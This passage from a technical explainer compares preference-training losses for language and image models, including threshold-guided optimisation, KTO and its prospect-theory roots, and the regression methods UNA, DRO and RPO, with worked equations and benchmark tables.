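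None of these experiments tests training on unpaired ratings with a cross-entropy loss that uses SimPO's score and an offset, so how well that would work is unknown.

### Threshold-guided optimisation

A method for images and video applies the same theory to single scores directly. Bai, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Threshold-Guided Optimization for Visual Generative Models*, start from the condition for a response to gain probability under the KL-penalised objective:

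$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} > 0 \quad\text{exactly when}\quad r(x,y) > \beta\log Z(x)$$

The partition term is thus the reward at which the optimal policy leaves a response unchanged. Since nobody can compute it directly, Bai and colleagues replace it with one threshold for the whole dataset, usually the median score. Samples at or above the threshold count as good and the rest as bad. The loss is cross-entropy on the log-ratio score with an offset of zero, multiplied by a confidence weight

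$$w = 1 + c\,|q - \tau|$$

where $q$ is the sample's score from a rater or reward model, $\tau$ is the threshold and $c$ is a constant, set to 5 in most experiments.

Threshold-guided training puts the correction into the label rather than the offset. Raising the threshold turns some good labels into bad ones, whereas changing $\delta$ alters the score that counts as neutral. The confidence weight restores some of the gradation that the cut-off removes by giving samples far from the threshold more influence. A soft target also gives extreme ratings larger starting weights, but it gives a sample just above neutral almost none. Threshold-guided training gives that sample a full upward push of at least $0.5\beta$. Its hard labels also have no finite optimum.

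The method assumes that scores rise with the true reward, apart from noise, and that one threshold can adequately replace the partition term on every prompt. Bai and colleagues prove that with more data the trained model approaches the minimum of their loss, but that minimum need not be the optimum of the KL-penalised objective. They also state a bound on the share of wrong labels that depends on noise in the scores and error in the estimated threshold. The proof doesn't account for differences in the partition term between prompts. In the earlier example with an easy and a hard prompt, the method would still label B good and C bad even with perfect scores and an exact median.

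Their main comparison used Pick-a-Pic v2, a dataset of people's choices between two images. They scored each image by counting its wins, applied a median threshold, and trained Stable Diffusion v1.5, an image generator. For 3,200 prompts, the table gives average scores from three reward models that predict people's judgments of images. Diffusion-DPO and Diffusion-KTO are versions of DPO and KTO for image generators.

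| Method | PickScore | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20.71 | 0.246 | 0.138 |
| Fine-tuning on good images only | 21.09 | 0.273 | 0.474 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 21.14 | 0.259 | 0.367 |
| Diffusion-KTO | 21.24 | 0.287 | 0.737 |
| Threshold-guided | 21.45 | 0.296 | 0.760 |

The threshold-guided model had the highest average in all 15 combinations of prompt set and reward model. Diffusion-KTO, which also trains on separate good and bad examples, came close in most of them. Two other baselines, AlignProp and DSPO, had scores identical to the original model's on two of the three prompt sets, so beating them is weak evidence for the method.

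In another experiment, the training data did consist of single scores. Bai and colleagues generated images for 10,000 prompts and scored the images with reward models. For Stable Diffusion v1.4, the average ImageReward score rose from 0.141 to 0.235 with fine-tuning on only the good images, and to 0.352 with threshold-guided training. For Meissonic, a generator that fills in masked image tokens, the corresponding scores were 0.823, 0.922 and 0.937, so fine-tuning on the good images alone produced most of the gain.

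A 1.3-billion-parameter video generator had an overall score of −2.09 before training, where higher is better. Its score was −1.69 after fine-tuning, −1.37 with KTO and −1.18 with threshold-guided training. The same reward model supplied the training scores and the evaluation, which may exaggerate the gains.

The choice of threshold had a large effect on the average ImageReward score on one prompt set, which was 0.49 with a cut-off at the 10th percentile, 0.68 at the 30th, 0.67 at the 50th and 0.38 at the 70th. Bai and colleagues explain that a low threshold admits weak positives and a high one leaves too few positives. The partition term is never below the average reward of the reference model's outputs, so the theory alone might suggest a higher cut-off, but it doesn't account for how many positive and negative examples remain.

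The confidence weight seems to matter too. Images from the model trained with $c = 5$ beat those from a model trained with $c = 1$ in 59 to 67% of comparisons, depending on the reward model. No run used equal weights, so it's unclear how much of the lead over Diffusion-KTO comes from the weighting.

All of these experiments used image or video generators, and those with diffusion models approximated the log-probability from prediction error. Language models provide exact log-probabilities, but their prompts may differ more in difficulty, from simple arithmetic to open research questions. Bai and colleagues note that a single threshold may work poorly when scores vary widely between prompts, and suggest thresholds that depend on the prompt.

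## KTO and its saturating loss

KTO trains on single good or bad labels and uses the same log-ratio score as BCO, but its loss levels off as a prediction gets worse, while cross-entropy keeps growing. As a result, a response that the model badly misjudges has almost no effect on KTO training. Ethayarajh and colleagues derived this loss from a theory of how people value gains and losses.

### The value function of prospect theory

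Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes how people choose between uncertain outcomes. Its value function gives the worth that a person attaches to an outcome $z$. This depends on the distance $d = |z - z_0|$ from a reference point $z_0$, and on whether the outcome is a gain or a loss:

$$v_{\text{gain}} = d^{\,\alpha}, \qquad v_{\text{loss}} = -\lambda\, d^{\,\alpha}$$

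In Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiments with monetary gambles, the median person had an $\alpha$ of 0.88 and a $\lambda$ of 2.25. Because $\alpha$ is below 1, sensitivity diminishes with distance from the reference point. With $z_0 = 0$, a gain of \$100 has a value of 57.5 and a gain of \$200 has a value of 106, less than double. Because $\lambda$ is above 1, losses weigh more than gains of the same size, which economists call loss aversion. Losing \$100 has a value of −129.

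*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) gives the example of a gamble with an 80% chance of winning \$100 and a 20% chance of losing \$100. It pays \$60 on average, but most people would accept far less than \$60 to skip it. The median value function gives the gamble a value of about 20, the same as a certain gain of \$30.

The full theory also has a weighting function, which describes how people misjudge probabilities. KTO leaves it out, on the grounds that people never see a language model's full probability distribution.

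### From money to log-probabilities

In KTO, the outcome is the log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, in nats, rather than an amount of money. Training should raise this log-ratio above the reference point for good responses and lower it below that point for bad ones.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also replaced the power function with the logistic function, because the exponent made training numerically unstable. Both curves flatten with distance from the reference point, but only the logistic one has a limit. Under the power function, a gain of 200 is worth 1.84 times a gain of 100. Under the logistic function, $\beta$ controls how quickly the value levels off, and at $\beta = 0.1$ gains of 100 and 200 nats are worth practically the same. The saturation that distinguishes KTO from cross-entropy therefore comes from this substitution rather than from prospect theory.

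Two weights replace $\lambda$, one for desirable responses ($\lambda_D$) and one for undesirable ones ($\lambda_U$). Writing $s$ for the log-ratio score and $\delta = \beta z_0$ for the offset, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\big(1-\sigma(s-\delta)\big) & \text{if the response is good}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(s-\delta) & \text{if it is bad} \end{cases}$$

With both weights at 1, the loss is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. If the score is 2 above the offset, the loss is 0.12 for a good response and 0.88 for a bad one, compared with 0.13 and 2.13 under cross-entropy. If a bad response scores 10 above the offset, KTO's loss is 1, while cross-entropy gives 10.

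The weights depend on the label, whereas $\lambda$ in the original theory depends on which side of the reference point an outcome falls. With the default of 1 for both, KTO has no loss aversion at all. In practice the weights mainly correct for unequal numbers of good and bad examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend keeping

$$\frac{\lambda_D\, n_D}{\lambda_U\, n_U}$$

between 1 and 1.5, where $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples. A dataset with 1,000 good and 10,000 bad responses would need a $\lambda_D$ of 10 to 15 if $\lambda_U$ is 1. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, the documentation for an open-source implementation, gives a slightly narrower range of 1 to 1.33. Both recommendations give good responses at least as much total weight as bad ones, which is the reverse of loss aversion. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that the opposite balance may suit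 tasks such as preventing toxic output.

Prospect theory is thus better read as the inspiration for KTO than as evidence that KTO should work. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that people almost certainly value text differently from monetary gambles.

### The reference point

KTO's reference point is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ for the prompt, which is the average log-ratio over the trained model's own responses. A response counts as a gain only if its log-ratio is higher than that average. If training raises a good response's probability but also moves the model far from the reference model, the KL divergence rises too and the loss doesn't improve.

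This choice has a useful property in theory. At the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, a response's score is its reward minus the partition term. Averaging that score over the model's own responses gives the offset, and subtracting one from the other gives

$$s^* - \delta = r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi^*}\big[r(x,y')\big]$$

The partition term cancels, even though only one response has a label. With an exact reference point for every prompt, KTO would therefore compare each response with the average quality of the trained model's responses to that prompt.

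Computing it would require sampling from the model throughout training, which is slow. KTO uses a shortcut, pairing each prompt in a batch with the next prompt's response and the last prompt with the first response. It then averages the log-ratios of these $m$ mismatched pairs and replaces a negative average with zero:

$$\hat z_0 = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j \mid x_i)}\right), \qquad j = (i \bmod m) + 1$$

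If four mismatched pairs have log-ratios of 6, 3, −2 and 1, the average is 2, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the offset is 0.2. Training treats the offset as a constant, so no gradient flows through it. Ethayarajh and colleagues avoid the correctly matched responses because these are often unusually good or bad, which makes their scores unrepresentatively large. The estimate requires an extra pass through the model. It is also noisy in small batches, and Hugging Face recommends at least four examples per step.

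Because the shortcut uses one reference point for all prompts in a batch, it loses the exact version's advantage. The partition term no longer cancels, and easy and hard prompts again have the same neutral score.

The estimate can also have the wrong sign. The average log-ratio over the trained model's own responses is never negative, but KTO uses responses from the dataset, where the average can easily fall below zero. Jung and colleagues argue that clipping the estimate at zero then obstructs training because, like plain cross-entropy's fixed offset of zero, it resists the general fall in scores as the model moves away from the reference model. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Capybara, a dataset of conversations, the estimated reference point dropped to zero early in training, and KTO ended about as close to the reference model as plain cross-entropy did.

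But that model had already been fine-tuned on the chosen responses. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect the estimate to approach zero in this case, and suggest fixing it at zero to save computation. In their UltraFeedback experiment, which started from a model fine-tuned on different data, fixing it at zero lowered accuracy by 4.0 points on a mathematics benchmark and 3.6 on a reasoning benchmark. Jung and colleagues also compared whole methods rather than KTO with and without clipping. Their results show that the reference point can stop being useful, but not how much clipping reduces KTO's performance.

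### Human-aware losses and offline PPO

Ethayarajh and colleagues place KTO in a broader class, which they call human-aware losses. A loss belongs to the class if, apart from a constant, it is an average over the data of terms of the form

$$a_{x,y}\; v_{x,y}\Big(r_\theta(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim Q}\big[r_\theta(x,y')\big]\Big)$$

Here $r_\theta$ is the log-ratio times a positive factor, $Q$ is the distribution of responses that sets the reference point, $v$ is a nondecreasing value function, and $a$ is a nonzero coefficient. DPO fits this definition, with $\log\sigma$ as its value function and the rejected response's score as its reference point. Because it doesn't require diminishing sensitivity or loss aversion, a human-aware loss need not closely resemble human judgment.

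"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" tested whether it matters that a loss is human-aware by comparing two human-aware losses with two others on seven models of 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. The human-aware losses were DPO and an offline version of PPO (proximal policy optimization), the reinforcement learning algorithm that developers traditionally used with reward models. The others were SLiC, which combines a margin loss on pairs with ordinary language modelling, and conditional fine-tuning, which teaches a model to write a good or bad response depending on the marker that precedes it.

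PPO normally samples new responses during training, scores them with a reward model, and limits how far each update can change a token's probability. The offline version used a fixed dataset and replaced the reward model with rewards of +1 for every chosen response and −1 for every rejected one. The limit stopped the upward push on a token once its probability had quadrupled, and the downward push once the probability had fallen to a quarter.

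Offline PPO did as well as DPO on every model except Llama-30B, where it did significantly worse. This surprised the researchers, because the rewards didn't indicate how good a response was or which response it had been preferred over. The result suggested that good and bad labels might be enough with a suitable loss, and KTO was their attempt to find one. In their later experiments, KTO matched or beat DPO at every model size they tested.

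The PPO result is weaker than it first appears. Up to 7 billion parameters, preference training of any kind barely improved on supervised fine-tuning, so offline PPO's tie with DPO at those sizes is weak evidence that it works as well. Only three of the seven models were larger, and offline PPO fell behind on one of them. Offline PPO was also unstable and sensitive to its settings. Human-aware losses as a class did significantly better than the others only at 13 billion parameters and above, and because each group contained just two methods, many other differences between them could explain the gap.

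Later research has shifted attention from the loss to the source of the responses. Liu and colleagues found that training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on fresh samples from itself gave win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as training on a fixed dataset, whether the loss was DPO, KTO or GRPO, a newer reinforcement learning method. They closed this gap on a fixed dataset by regularly replacing the reference model with a recent copy of the trained model and limiting the influence of tokens whose probability had changed a lot. This works only if the responses are already fairly probable under the reference model. They justify the changes with the weighting function that KTO omitted, assuming that people misjudge a model's probabilities the way they misjudge a gamble's. The changes might equally help for reasons unrelated to human perception.

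### Gradients on misjudged responses

The derivative of $\sigma(z)$ is $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$. For a good response, the two losses therefore multiply the ordinary fine-tuning direction by

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{cross-entropy:}\quad & \beta\,\big(1-\sigma(s-\delta)\big)\\
\text{KTO:}\quad & \lambda_D\,\beta\,\sigma(s-\delta)\,\big(1-\sigma(s-\delta)\big)
\end{aligned}$$

With $\lambda_D = 1$, KTO's weight is the cross-entropy weight times the predicted approval. The table shows the effect:

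| Score minus offset | Predicted approval | Cross-entropy weight | KTO weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | $0.98\beta$ | $0.02\beta$ |
| −2 | 0.12 | $0.88\beta$ | $0.10\beta$ |
| 0 | 0.50 | $0.50\beta$ | $0.25\beta$ |
| 2 | 0.88 | $0.12\beta$ | $0.10\beta$ |
| 4 | 0.98 | $0.02\beta$ | $0.02\beta$ |

KTO and cross-entropy push almost equally hard on good responses that already score well. They differ most at a score of −4, where cross-entropy pushes a good response up about 55 times as hard as KTO does. Cross-entropy likewise pushes bad responses with high scores down much harder than KTO does.

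Every score starts at zero, where KTO's weight is largest, so every response affects training at first. A good response loses its influence only if training on other examples lowers its score far enough. This can happen without much visible change in the model. At $\beta = 0.1$, a score of −4 is a fall of 40 nats, or 0.2 nats per token for a 200-token response. A smaller $\beta$ keeps more responses in the range where they still affect training.

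Ethayarajh and colleagues tested how much the shape of the loss matters by training a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback with several variants of KTO. GSM8K contains school math problems, and BIG-Bench Hard contains difficult reasoning tasks.

| Variant | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard KTO | 53.5% | 52.6% | 12.5% |
| Reference point fixed at 0 | 49.5% | 49.0% | 12.1% |
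| No reference model, $\lambda_D = 1.75$ | 47.5% | 51.6% | 9.7% |
| $-\log\sigma$ in place of $1-\sigma$ | 42.5% | 43.2% | 7.4% |
| No logistic function | 42.0% | 6.1% | 10.3% |

The variant with $-\log\sigma$ is hard-label cross-entropy with KTO's reference point. It did much worse on all three benchmarks but better on a multilingual question-answering test, scoring 36.6 against 31.2. Without a logistic function, the loss keeps pushing every response equally hard throughout training, and reasoning performance collapsed. The results also depended heavily on the loss weights. Halving $\lambda_D$ lowered the BIG-Bench Hard score to 30.5%, a larger drop than switching to cross-entropy caused.

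Jung and colleagues found little difference between the two shapes. In their experiments the reference point had dropped to zero, so the only real difference between KTO and plain cross-entropy was the factor $\sigma$ in the gradient. The two had similar win rates. The learning rate complicates both comparisons. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that KTO usually needs 2 to 10 times DPO's rate and suggest starting at $5 \times 10^{-6}$. Jung and colleagues trained every method on UltraFeedback at $5 \times 10^{-7}$, which may have held KTO back. But Hugging Face advises against going above $10^{-6}$ for most models when $\beta$ is 0.1, so the right rate isn't settled either.

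### Label noise and underfitting

Saturation helps when labels are wrong. Suppose that a fraction $\eta$ of labels are flipped at random, and write $\ell$ for KTO's loss with the correct label and equal weights of 1. The loss with the wrong label is then $1-\ell$, so the expected loss is

$$(1-\eta)\,\ell + \eta\,(1-\ell) = \eta + (1-2\eta)\,\ell$$

If 10% of labels are wrong, KTO's gradient shrinks by a fifth, but its optimum doesn't move. With cross-entropy, the same errors turn a target of 1 into 0.9, which limits the optimal score to 2.20.

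The loss also gives little weight to correct labels on difficult examples. A correct answer to an unusual question may have a very low score because the model has not yet learned to write such answers, and KTO will then neglect it as it would a misclick. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge this risk of underfitting and suggest a lower $\beta$ and more passes over the data. The mathematics experiments by Yuan and colleagues are consistent with this account, since KTO produced the model that was worst at scoring responses but was the only method that didn't damage the model's ability to solve problems.

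Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove a result about contradictory feedback. Suppose a share $p$ of raters prefer A to B and the rest prefer B to A. DPO's optimum multiplies the ratio of A's probability to B's by

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 58. If the reference model makes B 100 times as probable as A, B is still more probable after training, even though most raters prefer A. With equal weights, KTO's update always raises A's probability relative to B's.

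This advantage is smaller than it sounds, because the theorem compares DPO's end point with the direction of a KTO update. DPO's first update also raises A relative to B. DPO then stops at a finite ratio, which is the purpose of the KL penalty, but nothing in KTO's loss limits the increase, so the response preferred by a 60% majority can end up with nearly all the probability. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that favoring the majority in this way conflicts with many theories of fairness.

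Adding the same constant to every reward for one prompt doesn't change the preferences between pairs of responses. Another theorem in the KTO paper shows that it does change how much people value each response if the reference point is held fixed. But the theorem doesn't show that KTO recovers those values, and KTO has no reliable way to recover them with one reference point for a whole batch.

*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* recommends DPO for preference pairs with little noise and few contradictions, and KTO for noisier data or responses individually labeled good or bad.

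### Why grades act only as weights

The algebra that protects KTO from random errors also prevents it from fitting a soft target. Treat a target $t$ as a split vote, with a share $t$ of good labels and $1-t$ of bad ones. With both weights at 1, the loss is

$$t\,\big(1-\sigma(s-\delta)\big) + (1-t)\,\sigma(s-\delta) = t + (1-2t)\,\sigma(s-\delta)$$

This loss is linear in the predicted approval, so its minimum is at one end of the range. The loss keeps falling as the score rises if the target is above 0.5, and as the score drops if the target is below 0.5. At exactly 0.5 the loss is flat, so the example has no effect. Under cross-entropy, the optimal scores for targets of 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9 are 0.41, 1.10 and 2.20 above the offset, whereas KTO pushes all three scores up without limit.

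The target affects only the strength of the push, which is proportional to $|2t-1|$. Under the linear map from ratings to targets, a 5 gets full weight, a 4 gets half, and a 3 gets none. This is a version of what Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest for ratings, labeling responses good or bad by a threshold and giving more weight to those far from it. They leave designing a loss for scores to future work. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) also says that KTO doesn't support numerical feedback, and Hugging Face's trainer accepts only true or false labels.

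KTO can't fit the target $t$ because its loss is linear in the predicted approval $\sigma(s-\delta)$. Saturation alone wouldn't prevent the fit. The squared error $(t-\sigma(s-\delta))^2$ also has a gradient that fades for extreme scores, but its minimum is at $\sigma(s-\delta) = t$.

### Distance between good and bad responses

A more general theory leads to the same contrast between KTO and cross-entropy. In *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025) interpret preference training as estimating the distance between the distributions of good and bad responses. Such distances are called divergences, and each loss corresponds to a different one. They match KTO with the total variation distance and BCO with the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

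A small example shows what this means. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses. Response A makes up 60% of the good examples and 20% of the bad ones, and B makes up the rest. The total variation distance is the largest gap between the two distributions' probabilities for any set of responses, which here is $0.6 - 0.2 = 0.4$. If good and bad examples have equal total weight, KTO's average losses on the two groups add up to

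$$1 - (0.6-0.2)\,\sigma_A - (0.4-0.8)\,\sigma_B$$

where $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ are the predicted approvals. The lowest possible value is 0.6, or 1 minus the distance, when $\sigma_A$ is 1 and $\sigma_B$ is 0.

With cross-entropy, a response's optimal score instead depends on how much more common it is among the good examples than among the bad ones. A is three times as common among the good examples, so its optimal score is $\log 3$, or 1.10 above the offset. B is half as common, so its optimal score is $\log 0.5$, or 0.69 below the offset. When the two groups are equal in size, three-quarters of A's labels are good, so a soft target of 0.75 gives A the same optimum. If A made up 21% of the good examples and 20% of the bad ones, its optimal score under cross-entropy would be only 0.05 above the offset, while KTO would still push it up without limit.

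These optima assume that each score can take any value. In a language model, the probabilities of all responses to a prompt must sum to one, so the two responses' scores can't reach their targets independently. The theory explains what each loss is meant to measure, but it doesn't remove the partition term.

In *f-GRPO and Beyond*, Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to numerical rewards. For each prompt, they sample several responses and treat those with above-average rewards as good and the others as bad, giving more weight to more extreme rewards. As in KTO, the rewards determine whether training makes a response more or less likely, and how strongly. Using each prompt's own average as the threshold avoids a neutral point shared by all prompts, but it requires several responses per prompt.

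*f-GRPO and Beyond* divides responses into good and bad. Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, apply the theory to rankings of five responses. They trained models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters with losses based on six divergences. Total variation, which gives KTO's saturating shape, was one of the two best, ahead of Jensen–Shannon, which gives the cross-entropy shape. So saturation can help even when labels are fairly clean. But they kept only rankings whose neighbouring responses had clearly different reward scores, which probably removed many of the difficult examples to which a saturating loss gives little weight.

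## Regressing the model's score on a reward

Regression methods treat a rating, or any other numerical reward, as a target for the model's score and penalise the squared difference between the score and the target, whereas KTO can use a rating only as a weight. ULMA used regression for its graded safety data, and several later methods use regression alone. These later methods differ mainly in how they handle the partition term.

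### The squared-error loss

In the equation behind DPO, the reward equals the log-ratio score plus the partition term. Let $V(x)$ be a method's estimate of the partition term $\beta\log Z(x)$. The loss on one response with score $s$ and reward $r$ is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(r - V(x) - s\big)^2$$

The gradient of the regression loss is again a weighted fine-tuning step, with weight $\beta\,(r - V(x) - s)$. The optimal score, $r - V(x)$, is finite for every reward, even for a thumbs-up coded as 1. $V(x)$ serves the same purpose as the offset but has the opposite sign.

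Rewards have units, unlike targets between 0 and 1. At $\beta = 0.1$, one unit of reward corresponds to 10 nats of log-probability. Ratings from 1 to 5 would put the best and worst responses 40 nats apart, and rescaling the ratings to run from 0 to 1 would reduce that gap to 10 nats.

The two losses also differ when approval is nearly unanimous. If the reward is the share of users who approve, an increase from 0.99 to 0.999 raises the optimal log-probability by 0.09 nats under squared error and by 23 nats under cross-entropy.

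### A bad response rated 5 by mistake

Suppose a rater means to give a bad response a 1 but clicks 5. With the logistic map from earlier (centre 3, temperature 1), a 5 becomes a target of 0.88. The matching reward for squared error is the logit of that target, which is 2. The correct label would have given a target of 0.12 and a reward of −2. The table shows the derivative of each loss with respect to the score, given the wrong label.

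| Score minus offset | Distance from the optimum | Squared error | Soft cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −0.15 |
| 0 | 2 | −2 | −0.38 |
| −2 (the correct score) | 4 | −4 | −0.76 |
| −8 | 10 | −10 | −0.88 |

The derivative of cross-entropy is the difference between two numbers from 0 to 1, so its size never exceeds 1. The derivative of squared error equals the prediction error, which can be arbitrarily large.

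The raw gradient sizes exaggerate the contrast, because a different learning rate can cancel a constant factor. A more informative comparison is between the mislabelled example and an ordinary one that misses by 1. At the correct score, the mislabelled example's gradient is 4 times as large as the ordinary one's under squared error and 5 times as large under cross-entropy. If the mislabelled example misses by 10, the ratios are 10 and 6. Cross-entropy therefore limits the relative influence of very large misses but not of moderate ones.

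The same is true of the score where training settles. If a response gets nine ratings of 1 and one mistaken 5, squared error is lowest at the average reward, −1.6, and cross-entropy is lowest at −1.42, so the mistake moves the score slightly further from −2 under cross-entropy. But if a faulty reward model gives the tenth label a reward of 20, the squared-error optimum rises to 0.2, while the cross-entropy optimum is only −1.34 because no target can exceed 1.

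Each loss corresponds to an assumption about noise. Squared error assumes that the reward is the true value plus Gaussian noise of constant spread. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) justifies this assumption by the central limit theorem, since the sum of many small independent errors is roughly Gaussian. The assumption is reasonable for an average over many raters or judge runs, and often for a reward model's scores. It fits a single rating on a five-point scale badly, because raters can only err downwards on a response that deserves a 5.

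Cross-entropy assumes that labels come from yes-or-no votes, so the noise in an approval share shrinks as the share nears 0 or 1. This assumption suits thumbs-up labels and shares of approving raters, but it fits less well for rewards with no upper limit, which a developer must first map into the range from 0 to 1.

Neither assumption allows for occasional gross mistakes such as misclicks. A developer could handle these by clipping extreme rewards or using the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones.

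### UNA

The simplest way to handle the partition term is to leave it out. UNA sets $V(x)$ to zero and regresses the log-ratio score directly on a normalised reward. Wang and colleagues justify this with a proof that the KL-penalised objective reaches its maximum when

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}} = \frac{1}{\lambda}$$

for every response, where $\lambda$ is a constant. They then take the special case $\lambda = 1$. But the probabilities must sum to one, which forces $\lambda$ to equal $Z(x)$. The proof therefore supports UNA only for rewards that happen to make $Z(x)$ equal to 1. If the rewards run from 0 to 1, for example, the loss starts by pushing up every response with a reward above 0, including poor ones.

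The main experiment trained four base models on HelpSteer2, with a reward that combined the ratings for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. For the binary labels, the chosen response in each pair counted as good and the rejected one as bad. The table gives the average score over seven benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following.

| Base model | Before training | DPO | KTO | Cross-entropy, binary labels | Squared error, ratings |
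|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 45.9 | 47.2 | 47.0 | 48.0 | 50.4 |
| Llama 8B | 44.8 | 47.6 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 51.5 |
| Gemma 4B | 44.3 | 44.6 | 44.3 | 44.4 | 46.3 |
| Qwen 8B | 56.5 | 56.0 | 56.4 | 55.3 | 61.4 |

Squared error on ratings performed best on all four models, though its learning rate was six times that of the other methods. On Mistral, nearly all of its lead over cross-entropy came from two benchmarks, one on common misconceptions and one on following precise instructions. On the other five, the two methods scored within about a point of each other.

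Plain fine-tuning might explain part of this. The models had not yet learned to follow instructions, and a loss that raises the probability of most responses at a high learning rate works much like supervised fine-tuning. The comparison didn't include a fine-tuned model, so we can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

### DRO

DRO (Direct Reward Optimisation) learns the partition term by training a second network, the value network, to output $V(x)$ for each prompt (Richemond, Tang and colleagues, 2024, *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*). The language model and the value network minimise the same squared error.

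For a fixed language model, the best $V(x)$ is the average of $r - s$ over the dataset's responses to the prompt. All scores start at 0, so $V(x)$ starts as the average reward, and responses with above-average rewards gain probability. In the earlier example of an easy prompt, answers A and B had rewards of 2.20 and 1.10, so $V$ starts at 1.65 and the loss pushes A up and B down equally hard. At the optimum for $\beta = 0.1$, the scores are 0.07 and −1.03 and $V$ is 2.13, which is the true partition term. The value network learns this value without summing over responses, because no other value fits both rewards while the two probabilities sum to one.

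Richemond and colleagues prove that this solution is unique if the data cover every response the reference model could write. They also explain that $V$ is essential when training on logged responses, because leaving it out changes the average gradient and biases the result. In ordinary reinforcement learning, subtracting a baseline from the reward only reduces noise, because the model itself generates the responses.

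The coverage condition is a serious restriction when every prompt has just one response, because the value network can set $V(x) = r$ and make the loss zero without changing the language model. DRO can learn from such data only if the value network can't predict each reward exactly from the prompt. The value network then predicts something like the average reward for similar prompts, and the language model learns from the difference between the actual reward and this prediction. A large value network trained for many passes could memorise the rewards and leave the language model nothing to learn from.

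The published experiments don't test this, because they used UltraFeedback, which has four responses per prompt. Richemond and colleagues trained T5 models with 770 million and 3 billion parameters and had Google's PaLM 2 judge their answers. DRO beat the starting model in 78.9% and 81.5% of comparisons, respectively, and beat KTO in 63.4% and 57.5%. KTO had less information than DRO, because it received only good or bad labels based on whether a reward was above the batch average. The largest of the three $\beta$ values they tried for KTO, 5.0, worked best, so a larger one might have narrowed the gap.

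In one DRO ablation, replacing the prompt-dependent value with a single value for the whole batch lowered the smaller model's win rate against the starting model from 76.6% to 72.1%. A shared offset therefore lowers the win rate, but training still works. Using one network for both the policy and the value was much worse, at 55.5%, so DRO needs the memory for a second model. A variant without a value network, which estimated the value term from the other examples in the batch, beat the starting model but did less well than the full method.

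T5 was already an old model family in 2024, and DRO has had little testing on modern ones. Matrenok and colleagues left DRO out of their comparison because it needs a second network and has no public code. *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024) points out that DRO can't efficiently use scores for individual reasoning steps because it gives each response a single reward.

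### Estimates from responses to the same prompt

RPO (Reward Partitioning Optimization) replaces the value network with a calculation. Faye, Azzag and Lebbah (2025), in *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning*, collect the dataset's responses $y_1, \dots, y_K$ to a prompt and compute

$$\hat V(x) = \beta\log\sum_{j=1}^{K} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j \mid x)\,e^{r_j/\beta}$$

This has the same form as the exact partition term, but the sum covers only a handful of responses instead of all possible ones. With a single response, $\hat V(x)$ equals $r + \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. Substituting this into the loss cancels the reward, and what remains is

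$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\beta\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big)^2$$

The loss is lowest when the model gives the response a probability of 1, whatever the rating. RPO would therefore teach the model to reproduce every response in a log of single thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels, including the bad ones.

Using several responses per prompt doesn't remove the problem. Suppose two responses have reference log-probabilities of −200 and −240 and rewards of 0 and 2, with $\beta = 1$. The formula gives a $\hat V$ of about −200, so the optimal gains in log-probability are 200 and 202 nats. The difference in reward changes these gains by only 1%, so training is close to ordinary fine-tuning on both responses.

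Faye and colleagues tested RPO on UltraFeedback with Flan-T5 models of 77 million, 783 million and 2.85 billion parameters. RPO beat DRO in 83 to 85% of comparisons with a Mistral model as judge and in 65 to 75% with a Llama model. It beat KTO in 83 to 94% of comparisons with the Mistral judge and in 61 to 72% with the Llama judge.

But RPO beat the untrained starting model about as often as it beat DRO, which suggests that DRO had learned almost nothing in this set-up. Richemond and colleagues had found clear gains from DRO on similar models and the same dataset. All the methods also used $\beta = 1$, which was KTO's worst setting in Richemond and colleagues' search. The results are therefore weak evidence that RPO improves on either method. They are also consistent with RPO mainly fine-tuning small models on responses from better ones.

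Noise Contrastive Alignment (NCA), the closest relative of the soft cross-entropy loss, also estimates the partition term from a group of responses. It frames training as a guessing task in which a response comes either from the reference model or from the optimal policy, with equal chances. Given a reward $r$, the probability that it came from the optimal policy is

$$\sigma\big(r/\alpha - \log Z(x)\big)$$

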